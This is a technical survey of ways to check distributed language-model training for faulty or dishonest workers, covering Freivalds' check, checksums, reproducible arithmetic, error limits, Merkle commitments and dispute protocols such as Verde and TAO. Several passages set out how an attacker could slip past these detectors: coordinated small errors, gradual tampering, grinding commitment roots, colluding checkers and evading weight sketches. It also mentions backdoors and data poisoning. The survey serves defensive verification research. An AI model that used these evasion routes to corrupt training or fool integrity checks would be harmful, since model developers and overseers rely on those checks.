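Many training programs never store the full matrix of attention scores, because it takes too much memory. To check these programs, the checker would have to recompute that part of attention or make the worker run a slower version.

The operations that the checker repeats limit the total saving. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites measurements in which matrix multiplication took between 42.8% and 96.6% of the running time of language-model workloads. Even if checking the matrix products took no time, repeating the other operations on the same hardware would take 3.4% to 57.2% of the original time. The check would then be about 29 times as fast as recomputation at best and less than twice as fast at worst.

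The checker also needs the result of every multiplication by weights, not just the message that leaves the stage. A stage of eight Llama-style layers has 56 of these multiplications in the forward pass. If each result is as large as the message, which is 67 MB per sequence, they total about 3.8 GB and would take five minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. The checker could request a few results at random, but like any spot check, this would probably miss brief tampering.

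Finally, the checker needs the inputs to each product, including the weights. A commitment to the weights is not enough, according to *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), because the checker has to multiply them by the random vector. As with recomputation, the checker must also have its own copy of the weights to catch a backdoor like that of Ersoy and colleagues. It could keep this copy current by checking the parameter gradients and updating the weights itself. This would take as much memory for weights and optimiser state as the worker uses, but far less computing power.

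### Slalom and later systems

Tramèr and Boneh applied the check to neural networks to speed up trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor described earlier. The environments available in 2018 were slow and had no GPU. In Slalom, the protected program sends each layer's input to an untrusted GPU in the same machine, checks the product that comes back and applies the activation function itself. For image classifiers, this was 6 to 20 times faster than running everything inside the protected area. The two processors had to be in the same machine because an image could require more than 50 MB of traffic between them.

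Tramèr and Boneh avoided the rounding problem by converting weights and inputs to integers and calculating modulo a prime number close to 2^24, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. They checked each product with two random vectors whose entries were between −2^19 and 2^19. A false product had less than one chance in a trillion of passing, and a false result from a 50-layer network had less than one chance in 22 billion.

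Computing Wr once, in advance, made the check even faster. For each new input x and reported output y, the protected program only had to test whether y·r = x·(Wr). The vector r must stay secret for as long as the program reuses it, and the chance of error grows with the number of uses.

Slalom handled only trained networks and left training as an open problem. One obstacle is that weights change after every update, so Wr soon goes out of date. Tramèr and Boneh suggested using very large batches, which language-model training already does. With 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, as in the earlier Agora example, computing Wr for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 17 million multiplications. Checking all the outputs of that matrix takes another 8.6 billion, so recomputing Wr adds only 0.2%. A harder obstacle is that weights and gradients vary widely in size during training, which makes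 them difficult to convert to integers without losing accuracy.

Most recent work still deals with trained models. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets a weak computer check a language model that runs on someone else's server. Such a model generates one token at a time, so each step multiplies a matrix by a single vector, and Freivalds' check takes as much work as the multiplication. *Maverick* instead encodes the weights in advance with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many positions, so the user can test just a few of them at random. With this method, a laptop and a desktop generated text from a 32-billion-weight model 81 to 270 times faster than by running it locally. Training would require encoding the weights again after every update. But its large weight products don't need this technique, because training processes thousands of tokens at once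 and Freivalds' check then takes much less work than the multiplication.

### Checksums for faulty hardware

Engineers have long used a similar test with a fixed vector instead of a random one. Huang and Abraham introduced it in 1984 as *algorithm-based fault tolerance*, to catch hardware errors. In the simplest version, every entry of r is 1, so Cr is the list of row sums of C. In the example above, the row sums should be 41 and 93. If a fault turns the 22 in the first row into 30, that row adds up to 49 instead of 41, and the check fails.

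*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains how a second fixed vector can locate the error. If its weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first row should give 1 × 19 + 2 × 22 = 63, but the faulty row gives 79, a difference of 16. Dividing 16 by the size of the error, 8, gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 8 there restores the correct value. This works only if a row contains at most one significant error, which is usually a safe assumption for stray bit flips.

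It is not a safe assumption for an attacker. Suppose a dishonest worker reports

C' = [27 14; 35 58] instead of C = [19 22; 43 50].

All four entries are wrong by 8, but the errors cancel in every row and column, so the row sums are still 41 and 93 and the column sums are still 62 and 72. The vector with weights 1 and 2 would expose this change, but in a matrix with three or more columns, an attacker can add 1, −2 and 1 to three neighbouring entries in a row, which changes neither the plain sum nor the weighted one. In general, each fixed vector puts one condition on a row, so two of them leave an attacker 4,094 independent ways to change a row of 4,096 numbers.

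With the secret vector r = (2, 5), the false matrix gives (124, 360) instead of (148, 336), so the checker rejects it. The error in the matrix's first row is (8, −8), which changes the first entry of the result by 8·(r(1) − r(2)). This change is zero only if the two random entries of r are equal. If the checker draws each entry from a million values, the chance that they are equal is one in a million.

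A random vector gives no protection if the attacker knows it before submitting the result. A worker who knew that r was (2, 5) could add 5 to the first entry of a row and subtract 2 from the second without changing the row's product with r, since 5 × 2 − 2 × 5 = 0. The worker must therefore commit to the result before the checker draws the vector.

Freivalds' check takes about as much work as a fixed checksum, so the randomness adds almost no computation. In practice, either can add more overhead than expected from the number of multiplications. Gao and colleagues report an average overhead of 12% for their checksums on Ascend AI chips, although their system also locates and corrects errors.

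### What faulty chips do to training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, using 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent errors. The researchers trained the same model on each of these servers and on a healthy one. Their software made healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference had to come from a fault.

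The errors came in bursts, and their frequency varied greatly between servers. The worst server got 2.9% of its attention outputs wrong on average, while three servers made no errors in that test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length. During pre-training, the loss looked almost the same as on a healthy server, even as the weights drifted away from the healthy server's weights. Fine-tuning was riskier. On one server, the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got every question wrong on a reading test.

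Ma and colleagues also added an all-ones checksum to the model's linear layers. It regularly flagged errors on only one of the 15 servers. They offer three possible explanations: the errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, the extra work changed the load on the chips and made faults rarer, or the faults occurred outside matrix multiplication. If the last is correct, a secret random vector would have done no better, and the checker would have had to repeat the other operations to find the errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that additional recomputation may be the best way to detect such errors reliably.

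Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits inside a GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Flips in the backward pass did far more harm than flips in the forward pass, and some raised the length of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10^19.

Their detector watches the size of the weight updates. Let R(t) be the typical size of an update at step t in the part of the model that changes most, μ the average change in R from one step to the next during warm-up, and ΔG the increase in the gradient's length. The detector raises an alarm if

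|R(t) − R(t−1)| > μ / (α·√ΔG).

At the chosen setting of α = 0.05, a rise of 1 in the gradient's length puts the limit at 20μ, and a rise of 100 lowers it to 2μ. After an alarm, the system repeats the step. In the largest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and the detector brought it back to 3.26. The test favoured the detector, though, because it used the backward-pass faults with the most pronounced effects and switched them off while the system repeated a step.

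Xia and colleagues compared faults in different parts of the transformer. They found that errors in values and feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Softmax and the later additions mask most of this corruption, but the altered attention still affects the weight updates.

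The TrainSDC defence computes queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other parts of the forward pass, it measures how much each layer changes the size of its input and compares this with the median of the other workers. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2^15 and later divides the gradients by the same number. Small gradients have many zeros in their exponents, so a random bit flip tends to enlarge them enormously. After scaling, a flip is more likely to shrink them.

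Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how well an all-ones checksum catches single bit flips in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The table sets these results beside the others:

| Check | Tested on | Errors caught | False alarms | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-ones checksum, Khosla | single flips in a product | 76% in exponents, 0 of 200 in the lowest digits | designed for one per million products | not reported |
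| Two checksums, Gao and colleagues | flips in a product | all in the top five exponent bits | none | 12% |
| Update size, Altenbernd and colleagues | backward-pass faults | enough to restore the normal loss | none in clean runs | about 1% |
| TrainSDC, Xia and colleagues | forward-pass faults in two models | 71% and 63% | 1 in 1,628 steps | 1.7% and 6.8% |

TrainSDC caught 86% and 78% of faults in the two models when a fault corrupted 100,000 values, but only 43% and 41% when it corrupted ten. It still kept the final loss close to normal, partly because many of the missed faults did little harm. In the same experiments, the update-size detector added 11% to 12% to the running time, far more than the 1% its designers measured. The paper does not explain the difference.

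### What carries over to a deliberate attacker

The findings on how errors spread largely apply to deliberate tampering too, because a network processes a wrong number the same way whatever its cause. An attacker could use them to choose which values to alter. A dishonest worker computes queries and keys inside its own stage, so it could alter them there and send out an activation that looks nearly normal. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that gradient clipping multiplies the entire gradient by zero if the gradient's length becomes infinite. In data parallelism, one worker could therefore cancel everyone's work for a step by sending values large enough to make the averaged gradient's length infinite, unless the others reject such values before averaging.

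Small errors can do harm when an attacker chooses them. Random errors partly cancel, but an attacker can make small errors all push in the same direction, as in "A Little Is Enough". Altenbernd and colleagues saw no noticeable effect from flipped sign bits in occasional instructions. But in the SENTINEL experiments, attackers who persistently flipped 1% of the signs in their activation gradients raised perplexity by about 17%.

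Several of the detectors also depend on faults being random. TrainSDC and the update-size detector both repeat a calculation on the same hardware and rely on a fault not recurring in the same way, but a dishonest worker can give the same false answer twice. Multiplying the loss by 2^15 protects against flipped bits, but an attacker can write any number. An attacker who increases the tampering gradually would also avoid the sudden jump in update size that triggers detection.

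TrainSDC's comparison between workers has two further gaps. It measures only the size of a layer's output, so it misses a reversal of every sign. It also raises an alarm only if the most unusual worker's score is at least 1.5 times the next highest, which helps avoid false alarms when training itself changes. Two attackers who deviate by the same amount would therefore not trigger the alarm unless they sent non-finite values.

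The guarantee of Freivalds' check doesn't depend on how an error arose, so it holds against attackers as well as faults. But someone other than the worker being checked must run it. If worker (3,1) checks (2,1) and they collude, (3,1) can reveal the random vector in advance or report that the products were correct.

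## How can a checker tell tampering from rounding differences?

Two honest workers can get slightly different numbers from the same calculation, so a checker that requires an exact match will accuse honest workers. The organiser can prevent this by making every worker round in the same way. That adds 2% to 8% to training time on identical GPUs, but one run was five to seven times slower when results had to match on any hardware. Alternatively, the checker can accept small differences. Tight limits on those differences blocked every attack in tests on trained models, but the tests did not cover training, where small permitted errors might build up.

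### Why honest results differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each 0.004 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

The same happens with the 32-bit numbers common in training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding the first two numbers first gives 23.3828144, while adding 10.02 and 0.2 first gives 23.3828125. The stored results differ only in the last bit, but one such difference among the 16.8 million numbers in an activation changes the activation's hash.

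GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and each type of GPU divides the work differently, which changes the order of addition. The order can also change on a single GPU, because software chooses among several versions of an operation, partly based on timing measurements, and some operations add partial results in whatever order the threads finish.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of differences between chips. Some chips multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random number generators on different chips produce different sequences from the same seed.

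### Identical results on identical GPUs

Software settings can fix the order of operations on one type of GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured how much this slows training, as part of a design for proving that a training run was honest. They trained a seven-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, using a form of data parallelism that divides the stored weights among the GPUs. Fixing the order increased the time per step by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the extra time came from the backward pass of attention.

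Repeatable sums are harder to get with tensor parallelism. When GPUs in one server combined more than 128 MB of partial results, the fast method no longer gave repeatable sums, and the two repeatable methods reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better of these could make a training step take 6% to 10% longer, though they expect much of the delay to overlap with other computation. They propose writing a faster repeatable method. Pipeline parallelism doesn't add this problem, because passing an activation to the next stage involves no addition.

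A spot check may also require *batch invariance*, meaning that the result for one sequence does not depend on what else is in the batch. Without it, a checker that recomputes one sequence alone could get different numbers than the worker that processed it with others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for a training system with this property. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for an earlier set of batch-invariant operations. *EigenAI* (2026), which covers only trained models, reports that its fixed-order operations keep 95% to 98% of the standard speed.

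These settings suit a company cluster with one type of GPU. In a mixed volunteer network, the organiser would need to check each worker on a machine with the same type of GPU and the same software.

### Identical results on different hardware

RepOps, a software library from Gensyn, performs additions in the same order on every supported chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how it multiplies matrices. Each entry of the product is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute many entries at once and in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the terms one after another, always in the same order.

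This leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity unused. Arun and colleagues report an overhead of under 30% for large matrices in their introduction, but their benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60% to 70% on another. Training a Llama model with one billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. These tests used one GPU at a time and 32-bit numbers.

A real training run had a much higher overhead. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. They extended the library to ordinary processors and Apple GPUs, partly by making every chip treat extremely small numbers as zero, as the most limited chip does. Anyone can now repeat a training step on a single machine and get exactly the published result.

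Training was 6.8 times slower on eight GPUs, and 5.2 times slower on 48, than with an optimised 16-bit version of the same model. Hashing the model's state after every step raised the slowdown on 48 GPUs to about 6.7 times. Arun and colleagues probably found a smaller slowdown because they compared RepOps with 32-bit training, which does not use the fast 16-bit circuits that large runs rely on.

The slowdown would have been 12.2-fold on eight GPUs if the group had kept 16-bit numbers. The group instead used 8-bit integers for the main matrix products, which was faster but may have reduced quality somewhat. By the end, the loss differed from the 16-bit version's by about 0.2.

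Fixing the order of additions may not be enough for formats with very few bits, because chips from different vendors round intermediate results differently. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, avoid rounding inside the sum altogether. Their method uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is one of 15 simple values, such as 1.5 or −6, times a power of two shared by a block of 32 numbers. All the products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of a common unit. If a(k) and b(k) are the two factors of each product, measured in such units, a 32-bit running total never needs rounding as long as

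Σ |a(k)·b(k)| < 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

With equal block scales, each factor is at most 12, so a sum of 4,096 products is at most 4,096 × 144 = 589,824, and the order of additions makes no difference. Larger differences in scale can push a sum past the limit, so CertiSum checks for this with quick upper bounds and recomputes doubtful results exactly. For attention and nearly all parameter gradients, it uses exact calculation from the start.

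In tests over 200 training steps, an eight-billion-weight model had identical weights and optimiser state on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. CertiSum added 12% to 61% to the time per step with large inputs, and up to 77% with small ones. It was still often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, but it needs recent GPUs that support the format it uses.

### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let GPUs add numbers in different orders. The worker and the checker both compute in 64-bit precision and round every layer's output to 32 bits. This usually removes the differences between GPUs, which begin in the last digits.

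It fails when two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In the earlier example, 23.3828125 is exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, 23.375 and 23.390625. The usual rule for ties rounds it down to 23.375, but 23.3828144 rounds up to 23.390625. Rounding therefore increases the difference from two millionths to more than 0.015.

The worker therefore logs whether it rounded each number up or down, and the checker copies that choice when its own differs. The log leaves out numbers that were already very close to a 32-bit value, because the worker's and checker's results could fall on opposite sides of that value without any tampering, and copying the rounding direction would then create an error.

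With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical models for the image classifier ResNet-50 and a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. Each step took the worker 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the checker 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The baseline was training without rounding or writing to disk, so it may already have included the extra time for 64-bit arithmetic, which is very slow on consumer graphics cards.

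The logs are large. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB for a step of only 512 tokens, although the checker used about 21 of its entries. Each entry takes 1.6 bits before further compression. For the eight-layer stage described earlier, the 3.8 GB of intermediate results from one forward pass would need a log of about 190 MB, nearly three times the size of the activation the stage sends.

A dishonest worker could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the worker choose among nearly identical models, because the checker copies a rounding choice only near a boundary. But their published procedure does not make the checker test how close its own result is to the boundary, so a false entry could shift almost any logged number to the neighbouring 32-bit value. Adding that test would be simple and would narrow the attacker's options.

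The table compares the time needed for the same training work:

| Method | Results match across | Tested on | Time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | GPUs of one type | 7B model, 8 GPUs | 1.02 to 1.08 times |
| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs | 1B model, 1 GPU | 1.7 to 4.7 times |
| RepOps, Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, processors | 1.6B model, 8 to 48 GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
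| Rounding log, Srivastava and colleagues | three NVIDIA GPUs | models up to 117M | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 8B to 14B models, 1 to 4 GPUs | 1.1 to 1.8 times |

The baselines differ, so the last column is only a rough guide. CertiSum's baseline, for example, is its own 4-bit system without exact sums.

### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets each GPU round in its own way and sets an error limit for every operation, such as a matrix product or a softmax. Both sides of a dispute must start from the same inputs, which TAO ensures by narrowing the dispute to one operation.

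The first kind of limit comes from theory. Each 32-bit operation has a relative rounding error of at most u = 2^−24. For a sum of n numbers x(i), the total error is at most

γ · Σ |x(i)|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign. If the errors are independent and have a mean of zero, a limit 16 times tighter, about 4u·√(n − 1) or 0.000015, holds with at least 99.93% probability.

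The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU and recorded the distribution of differences in each operation's results, from smallest to largest. At each point in the distribution, they took the highest value and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. A worker's errors must stay below the limit at every point, so they cannot all be as large as the largest permitted error. For the two language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

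The group then tested whether its limits would stop an attacker who knew both the limits and the model. The attacker used an optimisation method to find small changes to intermediate results that would turn the model's answer into a chosen wrong one. The table shows how often this worked, with ranges covering wrong answers to which the model originally gave higher or lower probabilities.

| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
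|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Strict worst case | 14.6% to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The measured limits stopped all 1,250 attacks on each model, even when the group loosened them threefold. The paper's introduction gives 2.4% as the highest attack success rate against theoretical limits, but that figure is for the probabilistic version, and the strict worst-case limits were far weaker.

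TAO's software settings, which make the worker's GPU more predictable, added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. This figure doesn't include the checker's recomputation.

No honest run exceeded the limits in 1,000 trials per model, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an organiser who checked 1% of a worker's 512 messages per step would wrongly flag an honest worker about once every 65 steps.

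Limits this tight would close the gap SENTINEL left, at least for the messages the checker recomputes. Flipping a number's sign changes it by twice its size, while rounding differences in these tests were typically between one part in a million and one in 100,000. Yao and colleagues also found that the differences did not grow steadily from the first layer to the last, so a limit for the output of a whole stage may be feasible.

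Two features of large training runs would make this harder. The tests used 32-bit numbers, and rounding a result to the common bfloat16 format can cause an error 65,536 times as large as rounding it to 32 bits. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change its activation completely. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for close calls, but honest workers could still disagree about whether a case is close enough for the rule to apply.

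### What changes over thousands of training steps

TAO's attacks each targeted a single answer from a trained model. In training, the permitted errors persist in the weights. Over 10,000 steps, random rounding errors add up to about 100 times the error of one step, but an attacker who always pushes in the same direction could reach 10,000 times that error. Yao and colleagues propose extending TAO to training by first finding the earliest disputed step, but they ran no training experiments.

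If the permitted error is always a small fraction of the true update, errors that all push in the same direction still have little effect. With a limit of one part in 100,000, the total shift after 10,000 steps would be a tenth of one ordinary update.

AdamW could make the problem worse because it scales up updates to weights with small gradients. If a weight's true gradient is close to zero, a tiny but constant error could produce updates of normal size. TAO's measured limits restrict how many numbers may have large errors but not which ones, so an attacker could choose the weights with the smallest gradients.

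Donaghy and colleagues ran into a similar build-up without any tampering. An early version of OPEN-1B learned the spacing between the 8-bit values that represent its weights. Small, consistent gradients under AdamW kept pushing this spacing in one direction until the weights lost most of their precision. After about 2,000 steps, the length of the gradient in the first block of layers had risen above 1,000. The run shows that very small gradients can ruin training if they always point the same way.

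Honest runs also drift apart, which limits what a checker can compare. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three types of GPU with the same data and random seed, and the distance between the models' weights grew throughout training. The models' final accuracies were similar, between 89.9% and 90.7%. Changing the order of the training data moved the weights about 120 times as far apart as changing the GPU did, so the drift seems harmless.

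With 4-bit numbers, the differences are larger. When Rhyner and colleagues trained the same model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs without CertiSum, the losses differed by a median of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code within 200 steps. At some steps, the gap reached 13% and 20%.

Honest runs diverge over time, so a checker should compare results after one step from identical starting weights. But if each check starts from the weights the worker reports, it accepts all the errors that earlier checks allowed. If the checker instead keeps its own weights for many steps, it must widen its limits to allow for honest drift. Srivastava and colleagues cite successful attacks on *proof of learning*, an earlier method that accepts a training record if the recomputed weights are close enough to the reported ones. Methods that make honest results identical avoid this problem because the checker doesn't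 have to permit any error.

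## What do cryptographic commitments to intermediate values add?

A commitment fixes what a worker claims to have computed, so the worker cannot change the claim after learning which part someone will check. It does not show that the claim is true, because a worker can commit to an activation full of zeros as easily as to a correct one. A commitment is useful only if a random check or a dispute may follow. In recent tests on language models, making and storing commitments increased training time by up to 36%.

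### A Merkle tree over eight activations

Suppose worker (2,1) sends eight activations, a1 to a8, of 67 MB each. Let H be a cryptographic hash function, and let ‖ mean that two hashes are joined end to end. The worker builds the tree from the bottom:

1. It hashes each activation: L1 = H(a1), and so on up to L8 = H(a8).
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs: P12 = H(L1‖L2), and likewise P34, P56 and P78.
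3. It hashes pairs of those: Q14 = H(P12‖P34) and Q58 = H(P56‖P78).
4. It hashes the last two into the root, R = H(Q14‖Q58), and sends R to the organiser.

The 32-byte root commits the worker to all 537 MB. If the organiser later asks for a3, the worker sends it with the hashes L4, P12 and Q58. The organiser hashes a3 to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get P34, combines P12 with P34 to get Q14, and combines Q14 with Q58. If the result equals the root R, a3 is the activation the worker committed to, because a different a3 would change every hash up to the root.

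The three hashes take 96 bytes, and doubling the number of messages adds one more hash. A middle-stage worker in the earlier Agora example sends 512 messages per step, so checking one of them takes nine hashes. A single hash of all 512 messages would bind the worker just as firmly, but the organiser would need all 34 GB to check one message. Each leaf should also include the step, the sequence and the recipient, so the worker cannot present a correct activation for the wrong text.

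As with signed hashes, somebody must still be able to supply the data itself.

### Why the challenge has to come second

A worker who knows that the organiser will check a3 can compute a3 honestly and fill the other seven activations with noise. If the worker has to send the root before learning which activation will be checked, all eight are equally likely to be checked. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applied this idea to whole training runs, using a hash tree over saved versions of the model and recomputation of selected intervals.

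Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that if checks begin during training, an adaptive attacker can observe how often they happen and which parts they favour, and then tamper elsewhere. They recommend choosing what to check only after training has finished. That suits a customer deciding whether to accept a model, but in a shared pipeline an attacker could ruin the run long before then. An organiser who checks after every step can instead choose what to check uniformly at random, so the attacker learns the rate of checking but nothing about the next choice.

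Some designs use the commitment itself to choose which messages to check, so no verifier has to be online. This is unsafe if the attacker can calculate the choice in advance. Suppose a public formula turned each root into a selection of 1% of the messages. A worker who falsified all 512 would escape detection with only 0.6% of roots, but could change the last digit of one activation, compute a new root and try again. At the hashing speed Arun and colleagues report, each attempt would take about 10 milliseconds, and the worker would find a root that selected none of the falsified messages within about two seconds on average. The choice therefore has to depend on something the worker doesn't know, such as a number the organiser draws after receiving the root.

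### Verde: two workers and a weak referee

When two workers return different results, the organiser could find out which is wrong by recomputing the whole job. In Verde (Arun et al.), both workers run the entire training job and a referee with little computing power compares their hashes, so the organiser only has to recompute a single operation, such as one matrix product.

Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each worker saves and hashes its weights and optimiser state every 400 steps, 20 times in all. If the final hashes differ, the referee looks for the first disagreement:

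1. The hashes match at step 4,000 and differ at step 4,400. Both workers repeat those 400 steps and hash every 20th.
2. The new hashes match at step 4,240 and differ at step 4,260. Both workers repeat those 20 steps and hash each one.
3. The hashes first differ after step 4,251. Each worker lists a hash for every operation in that step, including the backward pass and the weight update.
4. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ and asks both workers for its details.

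The workers repeat 420 steps, or 5.25% of the job. In general, with N saved states at each level, the repeated share is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. Storing the weights of an eight-billion-weight model takes a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100.

Each state's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the operations of the latest step. The referee checks that the lists in step 3 produce the roots the workers sent earlier, so neither worker can change its account during the dispute.

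The referee's next step depends on how the two workers' descriptions of the disputed operation differ. If they name different operations, the referee looks up the correct one in the model's specification. If they name different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. An input from the starting state needs a Merkle proof, which only the honest worker can supply, and an input from an earlier operation must match an output that both workers have already agreed on. The referee repeats the disputed operation only if the workers agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. Repeating it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

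If at least one worker is honest, the referee always accepts the honest result. That is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if both workers return the same false result, there is no dispute, and if they return different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other.

Hashing took under a second for a model with 66 million weights, about 2.5 seconds for one billion and about 15 seconds for eight billion. Hashing after every step would slow training substantially, but hashing 20 times per run adds negligible time. The main overhead comes from having at least two workers do the whole job, which at least doubles the total computation. Honest workers must also get identical results, which adds the slowdown of RepOps.

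Arun and colleagues designed Verde for jobs that fit on one GPU and left pipelines to future work, but the principle carries over easily to them. If two complete pipelines process the same text from the same weights, the first message whose hashes differ identifies the stage where one pipeline went wrong, and only that stage's two workers could be at fault.

### TAO: disputes without identical results

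TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, starts with one worker instead of two. The worker publishes a commitment to the model, input and output. The result becomes final unless a challenger repeats the calculation within a set period and finds a difference larger than rounding can explain.

In a dispute, the worker cuts the model's list of operations into slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the slices and names the first one whose output falls outside the error limits. They repeat this within that slice until one operation is left. The hashes only hold the worker to its earlier statements. Unlike in Verde, they cannot locate the disagreement, because honest results on different GPUs have different hashes.

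With two slices per round, disputes over four trained models took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass. Cutting BERT-large into 12 slices instead of two reduced the rounds from about 11 to three.

Settling the last operation requires more trust than in Verde. The theoretical rounding limits are enough to settle clear cases, but for the tighter, measured limits, a committee repeats the operation and votes, so most of its members must be honest. In return, workers can use ordinary GPU software, and nobody has to duplicate every calculation.

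TAO accepts any result that nobody checks, so Yao and colleagues add random audits and deposits. Like other penalties, these deter free riders better than saboteurs. The group's analysis excludes saboteurs by assuming that a carefully targeted attack costs more than the worker's reward, so nobody would attempt it.

### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, let a developer prove to outsiders how it trained a model, without a second full run. An attesting program runs beside the training software and handles each step as follows:

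1. Before the update, it records a compact sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state and a hash of the data.
2. After the update, it records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way.
3. It derives a random number from these records and a secret key, then replaces the key so that nobody can try again with different records.
4. If the number falls within the lowest 1%, it repeats the update and compares the results.

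The records form a chain, in which each step has to begin with the weights that the previous step produced.

The sketch multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed directions. For example, a row with weights (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Changing one weight always changes this number, but changing both can leave it at 5, as with (3.8, 3.4). In general, an attacker has to change at least l + 1 weights in the same row to evade a sketch with l directions.

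With two GPUs and a model of 2.02 billion weights, training with the method took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. When it repeated 1% of updates, the method almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model.

The mathematical guarantee is weak against small changes that the sketch doesn't register. When the program repeats an update, it compares the sketches and the full optimiser state, but only one randomly chosen weight. If the sketch uses 64 directions, an attacker could evade it by changing 65 weights, and in this model the random check would pick one of them about once in 31 million attempts. Liu and Sharma rely on experiments to test such changes. They optimised changes to a 100-million-weight model to evade the sketch, and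 it still detected every altered model they report.

A single false update is also likely to go unchecked. If the program checks 1% of updates, a developer who falsifies one has a 99% chance of success on the first run. Liu and Sharma write that a cheating developer would need about 100 full training runs to get past such a check, but 100 is the average number of updates that pass before the program checks one.

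The scheme depends entirely on the attesting program, which runs on the developer's own machine and holds the secret keys. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make it hard to analyse, and they assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour, copy its code elsewhere or modify it unnoticed. The evidence for this assumption is thin. They gave the program to an AI agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a convincing false record in eight hours, and they say they did not carry out a full professional audit. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the assumption, but their fast version doesn't use one.

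### Committing to pipeline messages

The closest existing system to committed pipeline messages is AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues built for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. It divides the model into blocks of a few layers and the training run into blocks of a few steps. The provider hashes the activations and activation gradients that pass between blocks of layers, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each block of steps. One block's output is the next block's input, so a single hash serves both. The customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment recomputes them from the stored values.

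The results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, show how the size of the blocks affects the cost:

| Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 samples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

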